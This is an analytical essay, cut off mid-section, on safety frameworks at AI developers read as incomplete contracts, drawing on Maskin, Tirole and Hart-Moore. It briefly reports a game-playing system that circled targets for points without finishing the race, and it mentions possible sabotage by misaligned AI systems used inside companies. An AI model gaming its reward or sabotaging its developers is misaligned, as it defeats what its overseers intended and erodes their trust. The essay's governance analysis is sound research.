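# Unforeseen Contingencies and the Limits of Fixed AI Safety Commitments

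## Safety frameworks as incomplete contracts

A safety framework is an AI developer's public statement of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published one by December 2025. Publication was voluntary at first, but lawmakers in California and elsewhere have since based regulation on the frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance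 research institute GovAI.

People who draft safety frameworks are writing rules for systems that nobody has built yet. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described the exercise as an attempt to deal with risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge quickly. Parties to long-term contracts face much the same problem, and economists have debated for about forty years what those parties can do about it.

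### The conditional form

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments, which Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. The developer starts with a threat model, a specific account of how a model could lead to serious harm, such as by helping a small group make a pathogen. It then sets a threshold based on that threat model, a stated level of capability or use at which the framework calls for further safeguards. Staff run evaluations, tests meant to reveal the most a model can do, usually during training and again before release. If the results indicate that the model has reached the threshold, the developer has committed to applying the matching safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers or tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy). A developer that cannot provide the safeguards is supposed to stop. METR found conditions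 for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the threat of a terrorist attack with a known biological or chemical agent. A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create such an agent, and that help goes meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then requires security controls of a matching standard, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified adequate safeguards for that level, and it wrote that it would halt further development until it had.

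Safety frameworks of this form depend heavily on foresight. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if, among other criteria, its staff can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and can build evaluations that measure the capability. Areas that don't meet the criteria go onto a research list with looser duties. Both approaches are sensible ways to avoid tracking every imaginable danger, but where nobody has identified a pathway, there is no threshold, so no test result can trigger any action.

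### Why contracts have gaps

Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Both sides assume, without stating it, that the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. The example comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), whose paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* brought the economics of incomplete contracts into AI research. They compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that assigns a value to each thing a system may do in training, and argue that designers will routinely and unavoidably get it wrong for circumstances they did not think about. In one of their cases, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system got a high score by circling round the targets without finishing the race. Applying the theory to safety frameworks means treating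 the company, rather than the AI system, as the party whose behavior the contract is meant to govern.

The term "incomplete contract" is loose. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if its terms depend less fully than the parties would like on the "state of the world", meaning how uncertainties about the future turn out. He concedes that this definition is broad enough to include ordinary insurance. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the field, found no clear definition in the literature, only a family of cases that economists recognise when they see them. This section uses Maskin's definition because he also lists three reasons for incompleteness, which matter more here than the exact definition.

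Some circumstances are unverifiable. The parties may know what happened, but whoever enforces the contract, such as a court, cannot establish it. Capability thresholds often have this problem. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. An outsider would have less evidence to judge by. Biological thresholds are even harder to verify. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. In Maskin's model, both parties know the true values by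 the end and only the enforcer does not. The biological case is harder because the developer is partly uncertain too. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to both internal evaluations and expert assessments.

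Other circumstances are ones the parties could not foresee or could not describe. Maskin treats these together, and the difference does not matter for his purposes, but it does matter for a safety framework. An unforeseen contingency is one that the drafters did not think of. An indescribable contingency is one that they cannot specify in advance, even though they know that something of the kind may happen. Tirole's example of an indescribable contingency is a research contract in which both sides know that the research may produce an invention, but neither can say what it will be because the purpose of the research is to find out.

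Part of Anthropic's early policy was indescribable in this sense. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and described levels 2 and 3 in detail, but left level 4 and beyond "largely undefined" because the models that would need them were still several generations away. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a small unforeseen case. One of the company's thresholds is met when AI research becomes so automated that the rate of AI progress doubles. The text did not address a case in which overall progress stayed level or slowed down, but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The question seems to have come up only in discussion after the threshold was in force, and Anthropic amended the text in July 2026 to specify that such a case would not count. The gap had no practical effect at the time, but it shows how a carefully drafted threshold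 can omit a case that is easy to describe once somebody has thought of it.

Maskin's remaining reason is cost. The parties foresee a circumstance and could describe it, but writing everything down is not worth the effort. Anthropic gave a similar reason in October 2024 when it stopped prescribing particular tests in its policy: its most accurate tests changed so often that it had become impractical for the Board of Directors to approve each set in advance. Maskin accepts that cost is real but sets it aside because economists have no accepted way of measuring it. He also argues that being unable to describe circumstances in advance need not leave the parties worse off, so long as they can assign probabilities to their payoffs (what each outcome is worth to them). Much of the case for committing to outcomes rests on this theorem.

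The three reasons call for different remedies. Better measurement helps when a threshold is unverifiable, but not when nobody has imagined the threat. More drafting time helps include circumstances that were left out because they took too much work to write down, but it hardly helps with those nobody can describe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add some less innocent reasons, one of which also applies to AI developers. A party who privately knows about a missing circumstance may keep quiet because raising it would reveal valuable information. A developer usually knows more about its models than readers of its framework do, so it may have foreseen some of the circumstances the framework omits.

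### Control, hold-up and renegotiation

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what happens. Economists call the right to make that decision a residual control right. The idea goes back to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986 and to Hart and John Moore in 1988, who used it to explain why it matters who owns a firm or a machine. As Tirole reports it, Hart defines owning an asset as holding this right, which lets the owner use the asset in any way that an earlier contract, custom or the law does not rule out.

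Incompleteness matters because people look ahead. Tirole illustrates this with a research unit working for a customer. The unit chooses an effort *e*, which is also its probability of success, at a cost *g(e)*. A successful invention is worth *V* to the customer. Their combined gain is largest when a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, so that *g′(e) = V*. If they cannot describe the invention beforehand, they have to agree a price once it exists. If they then split the gain evenly, the unit gets *V/2* and chooses its effort so that *g′(e) = V/2*. With invented numbers, *V* = 100 and *g(e)* = 100*e*², the chance of success falls from one half to one quarter. This is the hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because the other can take part of the gain later.

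The result depends on who owns the patent. In the calculation above, the research unit owns it and can sell a licence. If the customer owns it, the customer can use the invention without paying, so the unit puts in only the minimum effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from Grossman, Hart and Moore the general result that control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit.

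Promising the research unit a better price at the outset may not help, because the parties can renegotiate, replacing the agreed terms once circumstances are known. Suppose the contract gives the unit 80 for any invention that the customer accepts. The customer can refuse a useful invention and pretend that it is worthless. Both sides would then gain from a new deal that lets the invention be used, and in Tirole's model they agree on 50. The unit expects this, so it works as if it had been promised 50. A term that both parties wanted when they signed can therefore lose its force because both will later prefer to drop it. Maskin and Tirole think that sufficiently determined parties can sometimes prevent renegotiation, while other theorists treat it as unavoidable.

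### Where the comparison fails

Like a contract, a safety framework addresses the future but doesn't cover everything that could happen. The two are otherwise not very similar, so conclusions from contract theory need adjusting before anyone relies on them.

A safety framework is a one-sided promise, with no counterparty who bargained over it, paid for it or gave anything up in return. Many of the cleverer mechanisms in contract theory, including Maskin's own solution, need two parties who both know the facts and have opposed interests, so that each can expose the other's false reports. To use such a mechanism for a safety framework, somebody would first have to create the second party, perhaps a regulator or an auditor with access to the developer's evidence.

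The hold-up problem also takes a different form in safety frameworks. Developers may well spend too little on safeguards, but Anthropic attributes this to competition. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Reassigning control rights within a single company will not solve this collective action problem among rivals. Hold-up more closely resembles the situation of people who rely on a developer's promise. A government might put off legislating because companies have frameworks, or an engineer might take a job because of a company's pledge, and the developer can change the terms afterwards.

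A developer can usually change its safety framework on its own. Discussing contract renegotiation, Maskin remarks that presumably both parties must consent to it. Consent matters because a party that wants to leave the old contract then has to offer the other something. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy was on its ninth version by July 2026. OpenAI sends proposed changes to an internal advisory group and then through its ordinary decision process. METR quotes amendment terms from all twelve frameworks, and none gives an outsider a veto.

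If economists find that a promise would not survive renegotiation between two consenting parties, it is even less likely to survive when one party can rewrite it alone. Renegotiation at least leaves both parties better off than they would be under the old terms at that moment. When the author of a safety framework amends it alone, no one else has that assurance. But no counterparty can block a correction or demand payment for allowing one, and a framework that its author can fix quickly may keep up with a fast-moving technology better than a contract would.

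Courts mostly do not enforce these frameworks either. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework". This has begun to change. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must give its AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and of each update within five business days. But developers have responded by putting legal requirements in separate documents, which leaves the promises that exceed the legal minimum with the least legal backing. Anthropic does this, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for, among other things, practices that go beyond them.

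Safety frameworks depend on reputation rather than courts for enforcement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 recalls that the plan never relied on ironclad commitments, only on the expectation that falling short would be embarrassing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such agreements relational contracts, in which the penalty for a breach is criticism, exclusion or the end of a valuable relationship. This kind of enforcement has one advantage over a court, because journalists and employees can act on strong suspicion without meeting a legal standard of proof. But embarrassment works only when a breach is clear, and Anthropic admits that uncertainty over its own thresholds left it with a weak case to put to the rest of the industry. Embarrassment is also weaker when other companies have low standards. GovAI worries that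 they will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, after which falling short would hardly stand out.

Besides punishing breaches, courts fill gaps in contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this their main point. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that appears in her way, although her contract never mentions vases, because she knows that judges, employers and neighbours would all read the contract as requiring this. Incomplete contracts work because outside institutions fill the gaps. With a safety framework, the company that made the commitments largely fills the gaps itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advisory group's advice on safeguards, and a Board committee oversees leadership's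 decisions. A company can therefore treat its framework's silence as permission, even where a judge might have found an implied duty.

The last difference is that the people harmed are mostly not parties to the agreement. Contract theory is about whether the parties could have done better for themselves, and Maskin's theorem about indescribable circumstances also concerns the parties' own welfare. The victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be people who had never heard of the safety framework. This undermines the borrowed rule that control should go to whoever has the most influence over joint profit, because most of the loss would fall outside that profit. The rule would seem to favour the developer, which knows its models best and makes most of the unwritten choices. Penalties do not easily fix this. Contracts in the theory work through fines large enough to change behaviour, but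 Tirole's research unit has no money, so its customer can withhold a reward but cannot impose a fine. A developer facing catastrophe is in much the same position. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few companies could pay compensation on that scale.

### Four positions

There are four main answers to the question of how a written commitment should treat what its authors cannot foresee.

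1. A developer should promise an outcome, keeping harm or risk below a stated level whatever its source, so that nobody has to list the causes in advance.
2. A developer should settle beforehand who holds the residual control right, and leave the unforeseen case to the judgement of that person or body when it arrives.
3. A developer should bind itself to specific acts and restraints and keep to them despite their gaps, because a promise that gives way to later judgement protects nobody from the interests of whoever does the judging.
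4. A developer should write the text in the expectation of surprise, with open clauses (general terms meant to cover cases that the text does not name) and set occasions for review, so that a new danger falls under some duty from the day it appears.

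## Position one: promise the outcome, whatever the cause

A developer that cannot list every way its models might cause a catastrophe could still promise to keep the risk of catastrophe below some level. The promise would cover dangers nobody has thought of as well as familiar ones. There is a respectable argument for this kind of promise in the economics of contracts.

### The irrelevance theorem

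Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, pointed out a tension in their own field. Economists who studied incomplete contracts assumed that the parties could not describe future circumstances well enough to write them down, but could calculate what they stood to gain from each possible investment. Without the second assumption, the economists' models could not predict how much anyone would invest. Maskin and Tirole showed that parties who can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs lose nothing by being unable to describe those circumstances. Economists sometimes call this result, which Maskin later restated, the irrelevance theorem.

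In a simple case, a buyer and a seller sign a contract before either knows which good the buyer will want. One good will be worth *v* to her and every other good will be worth nothing. They agree that the seller will name a good when the time comes, and that the buyer will either take it and pay *v* or refuse it and pay nothing. The contract doesn't describe the good, but it works because the seller earns money only from the right one and so offers it. They can divide the gains through a payment when they sign.

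To generalise this, Maskin and Tirole replace physical actions with numbers. The parties don't know what options they will have, but they can write down what each numbered option might be worth to each of them and agree which number to choose for each pattern of payoffs. Once the circumstances are known, one party lists the real options and supplies a "deciphering key" that matches each number to an action. That party could lie about the options, the key or the payoffs, so the contract also needs a procedure for catching lies. An incomplete list is the easiest lie to catch, because the other party can point to a feasible action that the list leaves out and a court can check that it is feasible.

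The theorem depends on several conditions. The parties must agree on the probabilities of the payoffs and on how their investments affect them. Both must know the true circumstances by the time they carry out the contract. A court must be able to tell whether a proposed action is possible, though it need not observe anyone's payoff. There must be a fallback, such as not trading, that the parties can describe in advance and that will be available whatever happens. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or be at least slightly averse to risk.

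Maskin and Tirole call the least obvious condition welfare-neutrality. Two sets of circumstances may differ in ways that don't affect what either party wants. A contract is welfare-neutral if it leaves each party as well off in one as in the other. Any contract written purely in terms of payoffs has this property, because only the parties' preferences distinguish one case from another. But the best contract is sometimes not welfare-neutral. Suppose a worker makes a widget, and hard work raises the chance of high quality without guaranteeing it. The widget comes out blue if he worked and red if he shirked, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, they can agree on a fixed payment for a blue widget, and the worker bears no risk. If they can't, his pay has to depend on quality, which is partly luck, so he bears some risk.

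Ordinary performance pay has the same problem. A firm's profit may be good evidence of a manager's effort, but once the firm has the money, the figure no longer affects what either side wants. A contract that rewards the manager for profit therefore has to name profit in advance. Maskin and Tirole were content to exclude such cases because they wanted to question how economists justified the models in the incomplete contracts literature, and almost every one of those models met their conditions. Anyone applying the theorem elsewhere has to check the conditions again.

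### The announce-and-challenge mechanism

Maskin gives a concrete example of a contract that catches lies. He adapted it from Moore and Repullo (1988), who had shown that procedures with several stages can bring about almost any rule for choosing outcomes in many economic settings. In his model, a seller spends *e*₁ on research that raises the value *v* of a good to the buyer. The buyer spends *e*₂ on a component that lowers the seller's production cost *c*. Both of them know *v* and *c* when they come to trade, but no court can verify either figure. The functions below are invented for illustration:

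*v* = 20√*e*₁ and *c* = 60 − 10√*e*₂

Spending on research is efficient until another unit adds only one unit of value. That happens when 10/√*e*₁ = 1, so the efficient investment is 100 and the good is worth 200. The same reasoning for the buyer gives 5/√*e*₂ = 1, so the efficient investment is 25 and the production cost is 10. The joint surplus is 200 − 10 − 100 − 25 = 65.

Without a contract, the hold-up problem affects both the buyer and the seller. If they bargain after investing and split the gains from trade equally, the seller stops investing when 5/√*e*₁ = 1 and the buyer when 2.5/√*e*₂ = 1, and the surplus falls by almost half.

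| | Seller invests | Buyer invests | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 100 | 25 | 200 | 10 | 65 |
| No contract, equal split | 25 | 6.25 | 100 | 35 | 33.75 |

Maskin's contract sets the price at the reported value plus the reported cost plus a constant. A constant of −67.5 suits this example. If both reports are true, the seller's payoff is

(*v* + *c* − 67.5) − *c* − *e*₁ = *v* − *e*₁ − 67.5.

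He receives the whole of any increase in value, so he invests 100. The buyer's payoff is

*v* − (*v* + *c* − 67.5) − *e*₂ = 67.5 − *c* − *e*₂.

The seller keeps any cost saving, so she invests 25. The price is 142.5, each party ends up with 32.5, and the surplus is back at 65. Without the contract, the seller would have had 7.5 and the buyer 26.25, so both have reason to sign.

The buyer also has reason to understate the value, and the seller has reason to overstate the cost. The mechanism deals with this in four stages.

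1. The seller announces the cost and the buyer announces the value.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's figure. The buyer then pays him a fine, and he offers her two deals, chosen so that she would prefer the first if her report were true. If she takes the first deal, the challenge has failed, and the seller pays twice the fine to a third party. If she takes the second, she has shown that her report was false, and the seller keeps the fine. Either way, they carry out the deal she chose.
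3. If the seller doesn't challenge, the buyer may challenge his figure in the same way.
4. If neither challenges, they trade at the price given by the formula.

Suppose the good is worth 200 and the buyer reports 150, which would lower the price from 142.5 to 92.5. The seller challenges and offers her "no trade at 0" or "buy at 175". A buyer who really valued the good at 150 would lose 25 by buying, so she would choose no trade. This buyer gains 25, so she buys, which exposes the false report. If the fine is 100, she ends up with 200 − 175 − 100 = −75 before counting her investment, compared with 57.5 if she had told the truth. The seller receives 275 instead of 92.5. The buyer can test the seller in the same way. If he reports a cost of 40 when it is really 10, she offers "no trade at 0" or "sell at 25", and he exposes his false report by selling.

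The seller cannot trap a truthful buyer like this. He has to choose deals that someone with her reported value would rank in a certain order, and if her report is true, she will rank them in that order. If he challenged her, he would collect 100 and pay out 200. But she would still lose the 100 she paid when he challenged her, which is a weakness of the mechanism.

The parties never have to describe the good in advance. Maskin and Tirole also found a way to reduce what the parties must describe afterwards. One party first proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. If the second party accepts, they only have to describe that one action.

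Maskin does not suggest that his contract resembles the ones people actually use, although he sees much the same logic in auctions and options. Insofar as such institutions achieve less than his mechanism would, he calls it an important unsolved question why nobody has supplied better ones. Researchers have since offered some answers.

### Slight uncertainty about values

In Maskin's mechanism, both parties know the values exactly, and each knows that the other does. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens if they are very slightly unsure, using a simpler mechanism of the same type. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, and the aim is for her to pay what it is worth to her. If she reports "high", she pays 14. If she reports "low" and the seller accepts, she pays 10. If he challenges a "low" report,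 she pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If she buys, the seller receives the 6 and her fine. If she refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9, and each of them gets the good with probability one half.

This works when both the buyer and the seller know the value. A buyer who values the good at 14 gains 8 by buying and expects 7 from refusing, so she buys. A buyer who values it at 10 gains 4 by buying and expects 5 from refusing, so she refuses. The seller can therefore challenge lies safely and has no reason to challenge the truth, so the buyer reports truthfully.

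Now suppose each of them sees a signal of the value that is almost always right, but the seller's is wrong about once in 100 times, say, and the buyer's only once in 10,000. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller who had seen a high signal and heard a "low" report would infer that she had seen a low signal. As her signal is more reliable, he would think his own was probably mistaken. If both values were equally likely to begin with, he would put the chance that the good was worth only 10 at about 99%, so he would not challenge her report. But a buyer who can predict this will report "low" whatever she has seen, so truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium. Aghion and his co-authors show that even if the parties can randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches the truth-telling one as the errors shrink towards zero.

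With another pattern of small errors, the mechanism has an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would believe the good is worth 10 and refuse to buy, so the seller is better off accepting 10.

The same problem can arise with any staged mechanism whose goal fails a test called Maskin monotonicity. To pass, a rule that picks an outcome in one set of circumstances must pick it again in any other where nobody likes that outcome less. Someone who values the good at 14 likes buying it at 10 at least as much as someone who values it at 10, and the seller's preferences are the same in both cases, so a rule that charges 10 when the value is 10 must also charge 10 when the value is 14. Contracts meant to make the price follow the value therefore fail the test, and for any goal that fails it, arbitrarily small errors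 can create a bad equilibrium.

One reply is that these errors are too general to be realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors consistent with this. But the buyer in the first case already knows her own value far better than the seller does, so the restriction doesn't remove that failure. The reply is stronger against the general result, which shows that a bad equilibrium exists but not that people would end up in it.

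### Laboratory tests

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, ran such a mechanism with real participants. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer with equal probability. To split that value equally, the mechanism set the price at 35 if she reported "high" and 10 if she reported "low". The seller could challenge either report. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and was then offered the good at 75 if she had reported "high" or 25 if she had reported "low". If she accepted, the seller received the price and the buyer's fine. If she refused, the seller paid a fine of 25 and the good was destroyed.

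When everyone knew the value, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged over 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful reports. Buyers accepted over 90% of the counter-offers that followed a lie and none of those that followed a truthful report. But buyers with a high-value good still lied more than 30% of the time, and about 10% of buyers lied in every period.

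Buyers' expectations seem to explain the lying. A buyer with a good worth 70 makes 60 from a lie that goes unchallenged and 20 from one that is caught. Telling the truth earns her 35, but she loses 25 if the seller challenges it. With a 90% chance of being caught, lying is worth 24 on average. Given how sellers actually behaved, telling the truth was worth about 32. But if she thinks the seller will challenge a truthful report more than about 18% of the time, lying looks better. The experimenters measured beliefs and found that most liars and most truthful buyers expected to earn more by lying. Much of the honesty in the experiment apparently came from a preference for honesty and had little to do with the mechanism.

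The experimenters then added uncertainty by showing buyers and sellers in some sessions signals that were right 95% or 90% of the time. Lying by buyers who had seen a high signal rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall as they gained experience. Signals that were right 99% of the time led to about as much lying as those that were right 95% of the time. This fits the theory's prediction that very small errors can do a lot of damage, although it doesn't show that buyers lied for the reasons given in the theory.

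In a simpler version of the mechanism, the seller could not challenge a buyer who reported "high", so a buyer could truthfully report a high value without risk. This greatly reduced lying when everyone knew the value, but lying remained common when the signals were imperfect. The simpler version also works only when just one party has something to report, so it could not replace a mechanism like Maskin's, in which both do.

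Resentment is another problem. In the worked example above, the buyer who has been caught reporting 150 is supposed to buy at 175 because she gains 25. If she is angry, she can give up the 25 and choose "no trade" instead, which makes the seller's challenge fail and leaves him 365 worse off. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines do provoke such retaliation against legitimate challenges. They explained the behaviour by adding a taste for reciprocity to the theory, and used this to design a new mechanism that produced high rates of truth-telling. Aghion and colleagues had deliberately made retaliation expensive in their experiment, where refusing a counter-offer cost a caught buyer 45, so it is unlikely to explain the lies they observed when everyone knew the value.

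These experiments suggest that mechanisms of this kind need to suit the people who will use them, and that doubt about the facts is harder to design around than fear or anger. They don't refute the irrelevance theorem, which is a claim about perfectly rational parties.

### Safety cases and "strong arguments"

No AI developer has signed an announce-and-challenge contract for safety, but outcome promises have entered the field through the safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed that a system was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that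 the rules gave companies no reason to examine the safety of the system as a whole.

A safety case starts from an objective. Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The objective applies whatever the cause. The developer must argue that the system meets it, and reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The argument holds only within a stated scope. In the same example, the developer allows a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model and must prepare a new case once the margin runs out. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases when future systems are poorly understood and safeguards are changing quickly, which is when drafters struggle most.

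The promise covers harm from any cause, but the argument supporting it still depends on a list of causes. In their sketch, the developer argues that the system is too weak to cause serious harm, then divides this claim into smaller ones about particular dangerous capabilities, which experts select. If the experts miss a route to disaster, each smaller claim could be true and the conclusion still false. A developer that overlooks a danger has broken no promise under an if-then commitment, but under an outcome promise it has failed to make its case, because it had to explain why staying below its chosen thresholds would keep the risk acceptable. That is an improvement, provided that somebody notices the omission. Critics of safety cases in other industries worry that omissions will go unnoticed, and argue that inadequate cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and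 review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction. In 2024, Anthropic stopped prescribing particular tests and began to require an affirmative case that a model was well short of the policy's thresholds. Its reasons included the effort of keeping the tests up to date and the concern that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks". The current version, revised in July 2026, goes further. It calls lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and concentrates on what a developer should be able to argue. Its recommendations for the whole industry set four capability thresholds, and at each one a developer "should make a strong argument" that certain outcomes will not occur.

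If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument should show that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The wording is broadest at the threshold for automated research, where the argument has to cover any user, even one backed by a leading state; malicious employees, including the chief executive; and the model acting on its own. Anthropic names no weapon or method at this level, so the argument would also have to cover an unforeseen form of attack.

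However, the recommendations call for a strong argument only when a model reaches one of the four thresholds, so they would not require one if a model caused a new kind of danger without reaching any of them. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that assess overall risk as well as specific threats, but in them it commits to explaining its reasoning and does not promise a particular level of safety.

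Anthropic has also not committed to following the recommendations. It makes one promise that comes close to a pure outcome commitment. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Earlier versions of the policy promised to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise because of the collective action problem among rival developers.

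Any outcome promise is difficult for a single AI developer because the developer controls only part of the total risk from AI. In Maskin's example, by contrast, the value and cost depend only on what the two signatories do. A developer could promise to limit its own contribution to the risk, as phrases such as "significantly more likely" roughly do, but nobody can observe what would have happened without its model.

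### What carries over from the theorem

The central idea applies to safety frameworks. A promise about harm doesn't need a list of causes, so developers can make commitments about dangers they cannot describe. A fallback is also useful, because a developer can write down "do not release the model" today and a court could check compliance later, whatever the danger turns out to be. This fallback is less complete than "no trade", though, because it would not stop a company from using the model internally. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI systems to arise first in models that AI companies use heavily themselves.

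The greatest difference is timing. Maskin's parties report *v* and *c* after they have learned them. A developer has to argue that its model is safe before anyone knows what harm it will do, because by the time the payoffs are known, the catastrophe may have happened. It can report only an estimate of the risk, and it is doubtful that anyone can make a reasonable estimate without knowing the cause. Maskin grants that forecasting payoffs may be too much to expect even of ordinary contracting parties.

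Any reviewer will also have slightly different evidence from the developer, and usually less of it. Aghion and colleagues found that truth-telling breaks down in this situation. Suppose a reviewer sees one worrying test result and then reads a confident safety case. If he believes the developer is honest and better informed, he has reason to doubt his own result and say nothing. A developer that expects this can overstate its safety case with less risk of being challenged.

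An incomplete list is also harder to catch. In the theory, the other party knows every feasible action and can name the missing one. A reviewer can likewise refute a safety case by naming a plausible route to harm that it omits, but only if the reviewer has thought of that route, so a danger that neither side has thought of will go unchallenged.

Maskin's two-deal test might be adapted to estimates of risk. Suppose a developer reports a one in ten million chance per year that its model will cause $100 billion of damage, an expected cost of $10,000 a year. A challenger offers it $20,000 a year to accept full liability. The developer should accept if it believes its own figure, but refuse if it privately puts the chance at one in ten thousand, because the liability would then cost it $10 million a year on average. But if the catastrophe would bankrupt the company anyway, the extra liability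 costs it nothing, so it can accept the offer whatever it believes.

Current arrangements include little that resembles a challenge with money at stake. Bug bounties come closest, since they reward outsiders for finding ways round a model's safeguards, but they cover only one familiar kind of failure. Anthropic's external reviewers may publish their disagreements, and the company has committed to choosing reviewers who do not depend entirely on AI developers for their income, which should reduce the fear of retaliation. But when a reviewer exposes a weak argument, the reviewer gets no reward and the developer pays no fine. The experiments suggest that a reward scheme could be fairly simple, since only the developer makes a report. Reviewers might be allowed to challenge a claim that risk is low but never an admission that it is high, which would protect honest developers from unjustified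 penalties. This would not solve the problem of imperfect information, which kept lying common in the experiments even under the simplest rules.

Welfare-neutrality causes a further problem because catastrophes are rare. In most years, neither a careful developer nor a careless one will cause a catastrophe. The difference between them shows in evidence such as whether staff ran a test properly or investigated an odd result. This evidence may not affect anyone's payoff that year, so a promise purely about outcomes cannot reward the developer's care. To do so, the developer and whoever holds it to its promise would have to describe the relevant evidence in advance, which brings back some of the drafting that an outcome promise was meant to avoid.

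A safety case partly compensates for this, because reviewers can examine the evidence of care without waiting for a disaster. But somebody must decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is, and thinks third parties should eventually determine which arguments are adequate. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer currently decide this for its own Risk Reports.

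## Position two: settle who decides when the text is silent

Somebody has to judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. People who hold the second position think that, for unforeseen cases, who that person is matters more than anything the drafters write. Their best support comes from two 1999 economics papers. Ilya Segal, in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, gave a reason why even a very detailed contract might be worth almost nothing. Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, developed a closely related model to answer Maskin and Tirole.

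### Many goods, only one of them right

A buyer and a seller expect to trade one good. They could name all *N* candidates today, but they don't know which one the buyer will need. In each state of the world, one "special" good is worth much more to the buyer than it costs to make. The others bring no gain and range from cheap to expensive. Before anyone knows the state, the seller can invest in lowering the cost of the special good. Both parties will later see the state, but no court will. The parties also cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate, so if their contract specifies the wrong good, they will trade the special good instead and share the gain.

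In a simplified version with invented numbers, the special good is worth 100 and costs 20 to make if the seller's investment succeeds or 60 if it fails, so the gain from trade is 80 or 40. Success saves 40, and the seller invests efficiently only if he keeps all of it. Without a contract, bargaining gives him half the gain, which is 40 after success and 20 after failure, so he keeps only 20 of the 40 that success saves.

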